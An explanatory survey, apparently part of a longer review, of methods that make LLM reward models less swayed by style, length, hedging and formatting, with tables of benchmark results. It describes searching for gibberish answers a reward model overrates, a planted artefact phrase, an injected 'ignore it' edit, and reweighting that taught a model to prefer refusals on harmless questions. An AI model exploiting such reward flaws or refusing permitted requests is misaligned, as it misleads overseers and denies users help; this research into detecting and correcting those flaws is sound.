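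In an invented example, a prompt asks when the Berlin Wall fell, and a hypothetical reward model scores six answers to it.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Chosen: "The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989." | 1.0 |
| Paraphrase of the chosen answer: "It was on 9 November 1989 that the Berlin Wall came down." | 0.4 |
| Rejected: "It fell in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up." | 0.2 |
| The rejected answer with a header, a bold date and bullet points | 1.5 |
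| A long, formatted guide to repotting a houseplant, borrowed from another prompt | 0.9 |
| One sentence about boiling an egg, borrowed from another prompt | −0.6 |

The model correctly scores the original true answer 0.8 points above the false one. However, it subtracts 0.6 points for a harmless rewording of the true answer and adds 1.3 for formatting in the false answer, which puts the false answer ahead.

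### Giving a paraphrase the same score

Wu and colleagues trained the model to score an answer and its paraphrase alike. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers one at a time, and had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each answer. The loss for an answer y with human rating s and paraphrase ỹ is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term pulls the score towards the human rating. The second penalises any difference between the two scores, with a weight α that the researchers set to 10. Without the first term, the model could reach a loss of zero by giving every answer the same score. (HelpSteer2 has five ratings per answer, which the model predicts separately, but the formula is the same for each.)

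They compared this with plain augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as one more answer with the same rating:

(r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, ỹ) − s)²

If the correct answer about the Berlin Wall has a rating of 1.0, the low score for its paraphrase adds 0.36 to the loss under plain augmentation and 3.6 with the penalty. The augmentation loss equals 2(m − s)² + ½(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))², where m is the average of the two scores. Plain augmentation therefore already penalises inconsistency, but with a weight of ½ instead of 10.

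The table shows accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs and on the altered pairs of reWordBench. The last column shows the drop in accuracy for paraphrases alone.

| Category | Training | Original | Altered | Drop (points) | Paraphrase drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| | Augmentation | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 | 3.1 |
| | Penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 | 1.4 |
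| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| | Augmentation | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 | 6.8 |
| | Penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| | Augmentation | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| | Penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 | 4.9 |
| | Augmentation | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 | 4.9 |
| | Penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 | 5.5 |

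The penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy from the original pairs to the altered pairs on Chat and Chat Hard. On Chat Hard, the drop shrank by 8 points, but about 4 of those came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On Safety, the whole reduction came from lower accuracy on the original pairs, and accuracy on the altered pairs also fell, from 75.3% to 73.1%. A developer who cares about safety prompts would be better off with the standard model.

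Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on altered pairs is a better measure of a reward model's quality than accuracy on the originals, which shortcuts can inflate. The penalty improved accuracy on altered pairs in three of the four categories. They suggest it didn't help in the fourth, Safety, because HelpSteer2 contains no safety examples. But the dataset has no explicit coding or maths examples either, and accuracy on altered Reasoning pairs still rose, so that can't be the full explanation.

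The training made rankings more stable, in that the model kept a larger share of its advantage over guessing when the inputs changed. On Chat Hard, the share rose from 20% for the standard model to 47% for the penalised model. On Safety, it rose from 73% to 80%.

The paraphrase column is more surprising, because the drop hardly changed on Chat Hard and grew slightly on Reasoning even though the training targeted paraphrases directly. This may be due to the weakness of the paraphrase test noted earlier, since a small detail often makes one answer in these pairs better, and a paraphrase can obscure it.

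### Adding style to the rejected answer

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead gave the perturbed answers a preference label. They looked for pairs in the Skywork training data in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o then added the feature to the rejected answer, and the new pair kept the unchanged answer as chosen and the altered one as rejected. In the Berlin Wall example, the correct sentence, which scores 1.0, would be labeled as preferred to the formatted false answer, which scores 1.5. The Bradley-Terry loss for that pair is −log sigmoid(−0.5), or 0.97, and the model can lower it by rewarding the formatting less.

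They made 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature and used them to train their four reward models further, one feature at a time. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena. Average miscalibration (how often a model disagrees with the human majority) fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and average RewardBench scores barely changed. The results varied greatly by feature.

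| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. The intervals may be wider than necessary, because they treat the results before and after training as independent samples even though both come from the same pairs.

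After training, the models chose the longer answer roughly 45% of the time, down from 60.1% and about halfway to the human rate of 33.7%. Miscalibration on length hardly changed, meaning the models got little better at telling which long answers people would reject.

Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the training, the models had chosen structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers slightly less often. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the result as overcorrection. The two increases could be due to chance, but lowering a preference that was not too strong to begin with would be expected to raise miscalibration.

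The researchers also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. Miscalibration fell by 3.6 points for length, 15.1 for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness, close to the reductions from separate training. RewardBench accuracy fell by about 0.9 points. Correcting several features at once therefore seems feasible, at least for these three, which all needed correction in the same direction.

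An earlier dataset used rejected answers with real errors as well as an appealing style. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers that showed a specific bias, but found it hard to get ones of the right difficulty. Asking for particular kinds of error worked better. They used two recipes:

- **Off-topic answers.** GPT-4 writes an instruction that resembles the original but asks for something different, then answers it. That answer becomes the rejected one for the original instruction. The chosen answer comes from a weaker model or an existing dataset.
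- **Erroneous answers.** GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes a convincing answer with a planted fault, such as a wrong fact or a missing part.

The researchers discarded pairs that two existing judges both got right, along with other unsuitable ones, which left 8,504. They trained an intermediate reward model on these pairs and a subset of FsfairX's original data. They then merged its weights with those of FsfairX, because further training alone can make a model lose abilities it already had. Average RewardBench accuracy rose from 85.8% to 89.8%.

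Park and colleagues also wrote a test of 80 examples covering six biases. The new model ranked 14 of the 17 length examples correctly, up from 7. But on "familiar knowledge" examples, where a well-known fact or saying makes the wrong answer tempting, the number correct fell from 11 of 12 to 7. With so few examples the fall is uncertain, but it is a reason not to assume that the new data reduces every bias.

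Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of label for the biases in JudgeBiasBench, generating rejected answers that each display a specific bias. They trained scoring models with contrastive learning, which teaches a model to separate good examples from bad ones, and generative judges with reinforcement learning. They report less bias and largely unchanged general accuracy. Because the training and the benchmark use the same list of biases, the result is stronger evidence that the training reduces the listed biases than that it reduces others.

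### Why penalising a feature differs from ignoring it

In all the new pairs in these datasets, only the rejected answer has the unwanted feature, which can teach the reward model to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. Suppose the chosen answer is better in substance by m points and the model adds b points for the feature. The loss is −log sigmoid(m − b), which keeps falling as b drops below 0, the value at which the model would ignore the feature.

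A tie has a minimum there. If the label says that an answer and its formatted copy are equally good, the loss is

−½[log sigmoid(b) + log sigmoid(−b)]

This loss is lowest when b is zero. The table shows how strongly each kind of example pushes b down, measured by the slope of the loss, using the 0.8-point margin from the Berlin Wall pair.

| Current bonus b | Feature on the rejected answer | Tie |
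|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.06 | −0.38 |

When the model overrates formatting, training on either the rejected answer or the tie lowers the formatting bonus, b, and the rejected answer lowers it faster. Once the bonus is gone, the rejected answer still pushes the model towards an aversion to formatting. If the model already has that aversion, the tie pushes b back up.

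The downward push weakens as b falls, and ordinary pairs can balance it if their chosen answers often have the feature. The size of the correction therefore depends on the mix of training pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on few or no ordinary pairs, and skew fell for all five features, including the two that didn't need correcting. Zhang and colleagues had shown that roughly 100 consistent pairs can create a strong preference for lists, so several hundred in the other direction could plausibly create an aversion.

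Park and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of counterexamples "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction", and they recommend using their data only to supplement other preference data. Their model shows some sign of this bias, since the RATE estimates described earlier suggested that it may penalise complexity. GPT-4 wrote 88% of the rejected answers, so the model could also have lowered its loss by learning to give lower scores to GPT-4's style.

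Training a reward model to penalize a feature sometimes matches what readers want. People usually rejected added jargon, so a model that ignored it would often disagree with them. The same penalty is wrong for structure, which people usually liked. To make the model indifferent to a feature, a developer can add it to the chosen answer in half of the pairs and to the rejected answer in the other half. If m is the chosen answer's reward margin without the feature and b is the reward the feature adds, the two losses are −log sigmoid(m + b) and −log sigmoid(m − b), and their average is lowest at b = 0.

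### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Unlike methods that deliberately add a feature to answers, the one in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) doesn't require knowing which feature to target. It assumes that two things can determine a preference: a contextual signal S, which depends on the prompt and both answers, and an artefact A, which depends only on the answers. Length, bold text and stock openings belong to A because they can be measured without reading the prompt. A good reward model should use S and ignore A.

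A reward model can't learn which of two features matters if they always occur together. Moving an answer to a different prompt separates its relevance from its length and formatting, because the answer keeps its length and formatting but no longer fits the prompt.

RRM, short for "robust reward model", takes each preference pair and borrows four answers from two other pairs chosen at random. This produces 14 new examples, labelled by two rules:

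- An answer written for the prompt beats a borrowed one (8 examples).
- Two borrowed answers tie (6 examples).

For the question about the Berlin Wall, the correct answer should beat the houseplant guide. So should the false answer, on the assumption that even a rejected answer is a reasonable attempt at the question. The houseplant guide should tie with the sentence about the egg. With the scores in the example, the three losses are 0.64, 1.10 and 0.95. The tie loss can't fall below 0.69, which it reaches when both borrowed answers get the same score. (These figures are for a model that outputs scores. Liu and colleagues used a generative model that compares two answers, with a target probability of 50% for ties.)

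The first rule also balances the artefacts. For example, bold text might appear in 60% of a dataset's chosen answers and 40% of its rejected ones. In the eight new examples, one chosen and one rejected answer are each paired with two borrowed chosen answers and two borrowed rejected ones. Bold text then appears in 50% of the winners and 50% of the losers, so rewarding it doesn't help the model on average. The same holds for any other artefact, even if nobody has identified it.

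Liu and colleagues upset this balance a little when they cut the dataset to a manageable size. They sampled half of the new examples and kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's probability was off by at least 0.2. This left 2.4 million examples, including the original 700,000. An ordinary model is most likely to fail when the irrelevant answer is longer or better formatted, so the filter keeps a larger share of those cases. In the resulting data, winning answers were slightly shorter on average than losing ones, which pushes the model somewhat towards penalising length.

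RRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%. Liu and colleagues also tested RRM on an artefact they planted by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen answers in the training data. They trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM model on this data, then added the same phrase at random to between 5% and 50% of a language model's answers and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. The RRM model picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. This is good evidence because the phrase was placed at random and so had no connection with quality in the test.

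A flexible reward model can fit these examples and still be influenced by the artefact, although the paper also argues that training on them removes any causal effect of the artefact on the model's preference. Suppose a reward model computes relevance × (quality + length bonus), where relevance is 1 for answers to the prompt and 0 for borrowed ones. Every borrowed answer scores zero, so borrowed answers tie with each other as labelled, and relevant answers with positive totals beat them. The length bonus still affects comparisons between relevant answers, which are the comparisons that matter in use. The result with the planted phrase suggests that real models don't fully exploit this loophole.

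Training a reward model to treat irrelevant answers as tied still lets it reward formatting on prompts where formatting helps, which a blanket penalty for lists would discourage.

### Changing the quality on purpose

An answer about houseplants is an easy opponent for one about the Berlin Wall. Beating it requires recognising the topic but not the date. Srivastava and colleagues describe this kind of augmentation as coarse, and their method, CROME, adds examples that differ in quality:

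1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, identifies the attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factuality or clarity.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse and to change as little else as possible. The improved version beats the original, and the original beats the degraded version.
3. Pairs of original or rewritten answers go under an unrelated question, with a tie as the label.
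4. A filter keeps the new examples that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

When the question is what year the Berlin Wall fell, a degraded answer might change 1989 to 1987. The reward model should score the chosen answer higher than the degraded one. Since the two answers have the same length and formatting, the model can't use either to tell them apart. This trains the model to be sensitive to errors, which training on paraphrases does not do.

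The ties discourage the model from rewarding changes in style that accompany changes in quality. For example, if making an answer clearer also makes it longer, the model could learn to reward the length. When the same two answers are paired with an unrelated question about houseplants, neither is useful, so preferring the longer one raises the loss. The total loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for the original and rewritten pairs plus λ times the tie loss, with λ set to 1.

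Srivastava and colleagues trained ordinary, RRM and CROME reward models on the UltraFeedback dataset. With Gemma-2-9B as the base model and a generative design that compares two answers, the ordinary model averaged 81.2% accuracy on RewardBench, RRM 82.5% and CROME 87.8%. CROME's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's across all six combinations of base model and design, but it scored lower than RRM on RewardBench's Chat Hard category in three of them.

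The researchers rebuilt reWordBench from its published description because its creators had not released it. CROME did better on 21 of 23 edits. In a second run, the smaller open model Gemma-3-27B wrote the new examples. The paper gives average accuracy for this run on both benchmarks.

| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.61% | 59.97% | 20.64 |
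| RRM | 82.53% | 64.68% | 17.85 |
| CROME | 85.15% | 67.90% | 17.25 |

CROME leads RRM by 3.2 points on the altered pairs and by 2.6 points on the originals, so most of its advantage comes from being more accurate in general rather than more stable. This may be just as useful to a developer, since a small stylistic bonus is less likely to reverse a ranking when substance makes a larger difference to the scores.

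Placing two answers under an unrelated question and labelling them as equal, or tied, gave the best RewardBench result. Rewriting the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen one, and labelling those two as tied, gave the best results on reWordBench. All the versions with ties beat a version that used only the improved and degraded answers. The researchers warn against labelling an answer and its paraphrase as tied, because a paraphrase can accidentally change the content and varies style in fewer ways than real answers do.

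They also prove that, in an idealised setting, the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. The proof assumes that changing an answer's quality never changes its style. Elsewhere they say that it can change the style, and this is one of their reasons for using the ties.

### Training on failures found by search

The methods described so far use alterations that someone designed in advance. Another approach is to search for answers that a particular reward model scores incorrectly and add them to its training data.

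Bukharin and colleagues used the search described earlier, in which a language model learns to write answers that one reward model overrates. They made each answer it found the rejected answer in a new training pair and used an ordinary answer with an above-average score as the chosen one. They added about 1,000 of these pairs, trained a new reward model from scratch and ran the search against it. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

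No person checked the labels of these pairs, and some may be wrong, since people in the earlier tests did not judge every such answer to be worse. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.29% to 83.99%, as expected, because that benchmark contains little of the gibberish that the search finds. Using more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, probably because the answers resemble one another and the model overfits to them. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training of a reward model and policy.

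Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, searched for good answers that the reward model underrates and bad answers that it overrates. To find the good answers, they used a language model trained to give preferred answers and, at each step, picked a word that lowered the reward from among its most likely next words. To find the bad answers, they used a language model trained on flipped preferences and picked likely next words that raised the reward. They kept a good answer if it scored below the original rejected answer, and a bad answer if it scored above the original chosen one.

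This added about 10% to the size of each of two safety datasets. The researchers then tested the new models on wordy answers, repeated phrases, capitalised words and misspellings. On average, their accuracy fell less than that of ordinary models or of RRM, which used eight times the original amount of data, but they did slightly worse on capitalised words. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% in one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% in the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these are differences of three and nine pairs.

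### When the training carries over

Nobody can train a reward model on every possible change, so it matters whether training on one kind helps with others. The best evidence that it can comes from paraphrase training. Wu and colleagues' penalty cut the average drop across all the other edits in reWordBench from 15.9 to 8.3 points on Chat, 17.1 to 8.9 on Chat Hard, 9.1 to 5.8 on Safety and 21.9 to 16.6 on Reasoning. One of these edits, which is very unlike paraphrasing, puts the better answer before the prompt and tells the model to ignore it. The drop for that edit shrank as the researchers raised α.

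A likely explanation is that paraphrases, typos and stray text can all distort a reward model's scores if the model depends heavily on particular words, so reducing that dependence helps with all three.

However, the penalty only affects preferences for features that the paraphrases change. Suppose a model adds 0.8 points for a list, and the paraphraser rewords every item but keeps the list. Both versions get the bonus, so their scores match and the penalty is zero. Paraphrase training would leave this preference unchanged unless some paraphrases turned lists into prose. A model corrected for one feature can also show a stronger preference for another. OffsetBias did better than the original FsfairX on the length examples but favoured lists more.

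RewardBench results by category also help show what the training changed. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, from each paper's own baseline. The methods used different data and base models, so the rows can't be used to rank them.

| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase penalty | −3.1 | −4.2 | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| OffsetBias | −2.2 | +15.6 | +1.2 | +4.2 |
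| RRM | −1.3 | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| CROME (Gemma-2-9B, generative) | −0.4 | +8.7 | +9.7 | +8.5 |
| Search by Bukharin and colleagues | −1.1 | +2.9 | −0.3 | +1.3 |

All five methods lost a little accuracy on Chat, and four gained on Chat Hard. Weakening a preference for style could produce this pattern, because the better answer in an ordinary chat pair is often more polished, while in many Chat Hard pairs the worse answer is.

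The large gains on Chat Hard may also come from training data that resembles the test. Most Chat Hard pairs come from a benchmark called LLMBar, where many of the wrong answers respond to a slightly different instruction. OffsetBias creates its off-topic answers in almost the same way, and RRM also trains the model to reject answers to other prompts. When Park and colleagues trained a generative judge without the off-topic pairs, its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 67.2% on LLMBar but by less than half a point on two other benchmarks. Without the erroneous answers, accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points on all three benchmarks.

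## Corrections that do not rewrite the training answers

Augmentation needs new answers and more training. Researchers have also tried to correct a reward model by changing its internal activations, its final scoring layer, or the weight of each existing pair in training. Some of these methods use rewritten answers to locate a bias, but they don't train the reward model on those answers.

### Removing a direction from the activations

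A score-output reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its internal state h. The scoring layer then computes r = w · h + c, where w is a list of weights and c is a constant. Fein and colleagues assume that a simple bias lies roughly along one direction in the space of these states. To find the direction for length, they average the states of padded correct maths solutions (h⁺) and of concise ones (h⁻), and take the difference:

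p = (mean h⁺ − mean h⁻), scaled to length 1

They then remove each answer's component along p before scoring it:

h_new = h − α(p · h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component. As a toy example, suppose h has only two numbers, one for correctness and one for wordiness, and the score is correctness minus half the wordiness.

| Answer | State h | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 2.0 |
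| Correct, padded | (2, 3) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Wrong, concise | (1.2, 1) | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The two correct answers differ only in the second number, so p is (0, 1), and the projection sets that number to zero. The padded correct answer now scores higher than the wrong one. The same formula works if the model scores padding too highly, because it removes the contribution of wordiness whether that contribution is positive or negative. But training pairs that put padding only on the rejected answer always push the model towards giving padding a lower score.

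Fein and colleagues tried this on the padding test described earlier.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer, before → after | Padded correct answer, before → after | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | −6.4 |
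| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | −5.5 |

The projection restored most of the 25 points that AllenAI-Llama-8B had lost to padding. DeBERTa's fall to 46.6% also counts as a success, since its high score had come from favouring long text. Without that preference it scored near chance, and the projection can't add an ability the model never had. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be statistically significant.

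For hedging, p came from pairs of answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Before the projection, hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Afterwards, no model lost more than 1.8 points. The models also became more selective about when they preferred the direct version. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B had preferred the direct version of the correct answer almost every time. After the projection, it did so 65.4% of the time when it had ranked the plain answers correctly and 33.7% of the time when it had not. The model evidently had some information about its own reliability, which a large, uniform bonus for directness had masked.

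The test used the same hedging phrase that was used to find the direction, so some of this success was to be expected. RewardBench 2 provided a better check. The projection changed the preferred answer in 257 cases across the five models, and GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as more uncertain than the ones they replaced (3.29 out of 10 against 2.40). The direction therefore covers more than that one phrase, though the difference in ratings is modest.

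Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length projection, and by the same amount when Fein and colleagues removed the directions for length, hedging and answer position together. The average drop slightly understates the loss in the other models because it includes DeBERTa, which started at 26.4%. Guessing among four answers would score 25%, so DeBERTa had little accuracy above chance to lose. The other four models lost about 1 point on average with the combined projection, and AllenAI-Llama-8B lost the most, at 1.9 points.

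### Where a single direction is not enough

Projection can also delete useful information. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for the confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high", the correlation between Skywork-Llama-8B's preferred label and correctness fell from 0.350 to 0.129. That model had used the labels best before the removal. Removing only half of each component (α = 0.5) left its correlation at 0.353. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, full removal raised the correlation from 0.182 to 0.386. The right strength depends on the model, and a developer needs labelled examples to choose it.

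For sycophancy, the researchers took p as the difference between answers that agree with a user's suggestion and answers that don't. No setting for removing p reduced agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. They conclude that user agreement shares a direction with useful signals, so removing that direction discards both.

### Editing the scoring layer

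If the scoring layer is linear, there is no need to touch the activations at all. Scoring h_new with the old weights gives the same result as scoring h with new weights, w − α(w · p)p. *BiasReducer* makes this kind of edit, but finds the direction differently and picks a strength for each attribute. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. The procedure is as follows:

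1. Train a small network on the differences between the states of chosen and rejected answers, using about 54,000 preference pairs. One output is reserved for each attribute. The length output, for example, must track differences in word count and move the right way when a rewriter lengthens or shortens an answer. A spare output absorbs changes common to all rewrites.
2. For each attribute, calculate the direction C in which the reward model's states vary together with that output across ordinary answers.
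3. Replace w with w − λ(w · C / C · C)C, where λ is the strength of the edit.
4. Choose the λ that changes scores the most while costing at most 2 points of accuracy on 13,172 held-out preference pairs.

Step 4 favours the largest tolerable edit, which may not be the one that makes the model neutral. The edited reward's covariance with the attribute output is (1 − λ) times the original. At λ = 1 the covariance is zero. At λ = 1.5 it has half its original size and the opposite sign, so a reward that tended to rise with length now tends to fall with it.

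This happened with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B on Arena-StyleConflict, where the shorter answer is always the preferred one. A single length edit raised accuracy by 16.4 points at the selected strength, but by only 4.0 points at λ = 1. Most of that gain came from going past neutral, which this test can't penalise. Averaged over five reward models, the gain on this test was 12.6 points at λ = 1 and 15.7 at the selected strengths, so overshooting doesn't explain the whole result.

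To choose edits for a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward varies with each one, ranks them again by how much each edit would change the scores, and adds the two ranks. One version applies the top edit, and another combines up to four. Neither version uses preference labels. In 35 combinations of reward model and bias type from JudgeBiasBench, the edits chosen by the combined version included the most helpful one 86% of the time, compared with 57% for four edits picked at random.

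Because the selection uses no labels, it can't distinguish a bias from a justified preference. If longer answers in a dataset are better, a good reward model's scores will rise with length, and length will rank high on the list of things to remove. The 2-point limit partly protects against this, but only on the pairs used to choose the strength.

### Editing compared with augmentation

*BiasReducer* includes the most direct comparison between editing and augmentation. One baseline trains each reward model further on RRM-style data, which includes answers taken from other prompts. The other, intervention fine-tuning, trains on counterfactual pairs for the same attributes the edits target. The table gives average accuracy over five reward models.

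| Benchmark | Original | RRM-style augmentation | Intervention fine-tuning | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.7% | 54.5% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

Editing has the best average on all three benchmarks, but RRM-style training did better on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models. Editing's lead on Arena-StyleConflict comes largely from RM-Mistral-7B, which rose from 20.3% to 56.1%.

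The augmentation baselines were probably weaker than the methods they represent. The original RRM trained a reward model from a language model on 2.4 million examples. The RRM baseline here started from finished reward models and drew its examples from a much smaller dataset. At least one of those models had already trained on millions of curated pairs, so a short extra round on older data may have improved it little. The paper doesn't give the learning rate or number of added examples for either baseline, so it is hard to judge how well they were tuned. It also doesn't test CROME, which beat RRM on average in CROME's own paper.

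Editing also had the advantage of using different edits for each benchmark, chosen after seeing the benchmark's answers but not its labels, whereas the augmented models had to stay the same. A fairer comparison uses one edit per model, chosen on the original preference data and applied to every benchmark. With this restriction, editing raised accuracy more than RRM-style training did on RM-Bench's hard pairs (6.6 points versus 4.2) and Arena-StyleConflict (10.1 versus 4.8), but clearly less on JudgeBiasBench (1.0 versus 4.6).

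All three tests can also reward overcorrection. Accuracy on RM-Bench's easy pairs would show whether the edited models had started to reject good answers for being long or formatted, but *BiasReducer* doesn't report it.

### Giving existing pairs different weights

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues correct the bias by changing how much each existing answer pair counts during training, without adding or rewriting any answers.

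To choose the weights, they estimate susceptibilities. The susceptibility of a benchmark loss to a training pair is the rate at which that loss would change if the pair counted for slightly more. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model for each of 74,508 pairs. The researchers instead make small random changes to one trained model, staying in the region where it still fits its training data, and save 400 slightly different versions. For each version, they calculate the loss on the training pairs and on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard pairs. If the versions that do better on a certain training pair also tend to do better on the hard pairs, giving that pair more weight should lower the hard loss. In symbols,

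susceptibility = −Cov(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

The researchers then set a target for the three benchmark losses, in which the easy loss rises, the normal loss falls slightly and the hard loss falls more. A pair gets a weight above 1 if it pushes the model towards this target and below 1 if it pushes the other way. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They then trained a new reward model from Gemma 2 9B on the reweighted data. A finer version of the method sets separate targets for five kinds of prompt.

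The last two columns apply the calculation used earlier for markdown, which separates a margin for being correct from a bonus for elaborate style.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | Substance margin | Style bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Reweighted, three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Reweighted, fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 0.56 | 0.43 |

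With three targets, hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, easy accuracy fell by 14.0, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The fall was intended, since the target set a higher loss on easy pairs. The style bonus shrank by about two thirds, while the substance margin stayed near 0.5. The new model is therefore no better at detecting errors. Its accuracy changed because style now affects its scores less, which helps on hard pairs and hurts on easy ones.

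Shrinking the style bonus is useful if the reward model will train a policy, because the policy then gains less from formatting and padding. But it does almost nothing to improve the ranking of a mixed set of answers. With a margin of 0.5 and no style bonus, the model would rank about 69% of pairs correctly, whether easy, normal or hard. Raising accuracy on hard pairs further would require better error detection or a penalty on style.

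The averages also hide large differences between domains. In chat, easy and hard accuracy ended up almost equal, at 65.5% and 65.9%, so the style bonus was close to zero. In code, nothing changed, and hard accuracy stayed at 29%. The correction went too far on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal. Accuracy on these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2% for easy pairs and rose from 74.9% to 89.1% for hard ones.

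Because each weight belongs to one training pair, the researchers could trace the cause to particular pairs. They found 2,112 in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27, and the labels of 27% of them had been swapped, which taught the model to prefer the refusal. Resetting these weights to 1 reduced the 44-point fall to 13 points and kept the gain on hard pairs. The version with fifteen targets avoided the problem without this repair, but its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler version.

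Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench as both the target and the test, so their gains on it are not evidence of gains on new data. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. The weights transferred to other models, raising hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Reusing the weights avoids repeating the susceptibility estimates, which took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

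### Why hard accuracy alone can mislead

Corrections that need much less computation can also raise accuracy on hard pairs while lowering it on easy ones. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares two methods that need no retraining. The first is the length calibration by Huang and colleagues described earlier. The second, introduced in the paper, finds neurons whose activity correlates with length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text, and fixes each neuron's activity at its median value so that it no longer varies between answers.

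| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | Style bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-gemma2-2B | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% | 0.6 |
| | Length calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% | 0.0 |
| | Fixed neurons | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 0.6 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% | 0.6 |
| | Length calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% | −0.3 |
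| | Fixed neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% | 0.6 |

Length calibration improved FsfairX by 30 points on hard pairs, twice as much as reweighting did, by turning its preference for elaborate answers into an aversion. The same method happened to leave GRM almost exactly neutral toward elaborate answers. Fixing the neurons didn't replace the preference with an aversion, but mainly because it changed so little.

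In a similar check, Wang and colleagues set the weights from the difference in answer length alone. Hard accuracy reached 72.0%, but easy accuracy dropped to 46.3%, and RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 9.4 points. They did not tune this version, so a gentler one might do better. Still, the results show that reweighting by susceptibility did more than penalise length.

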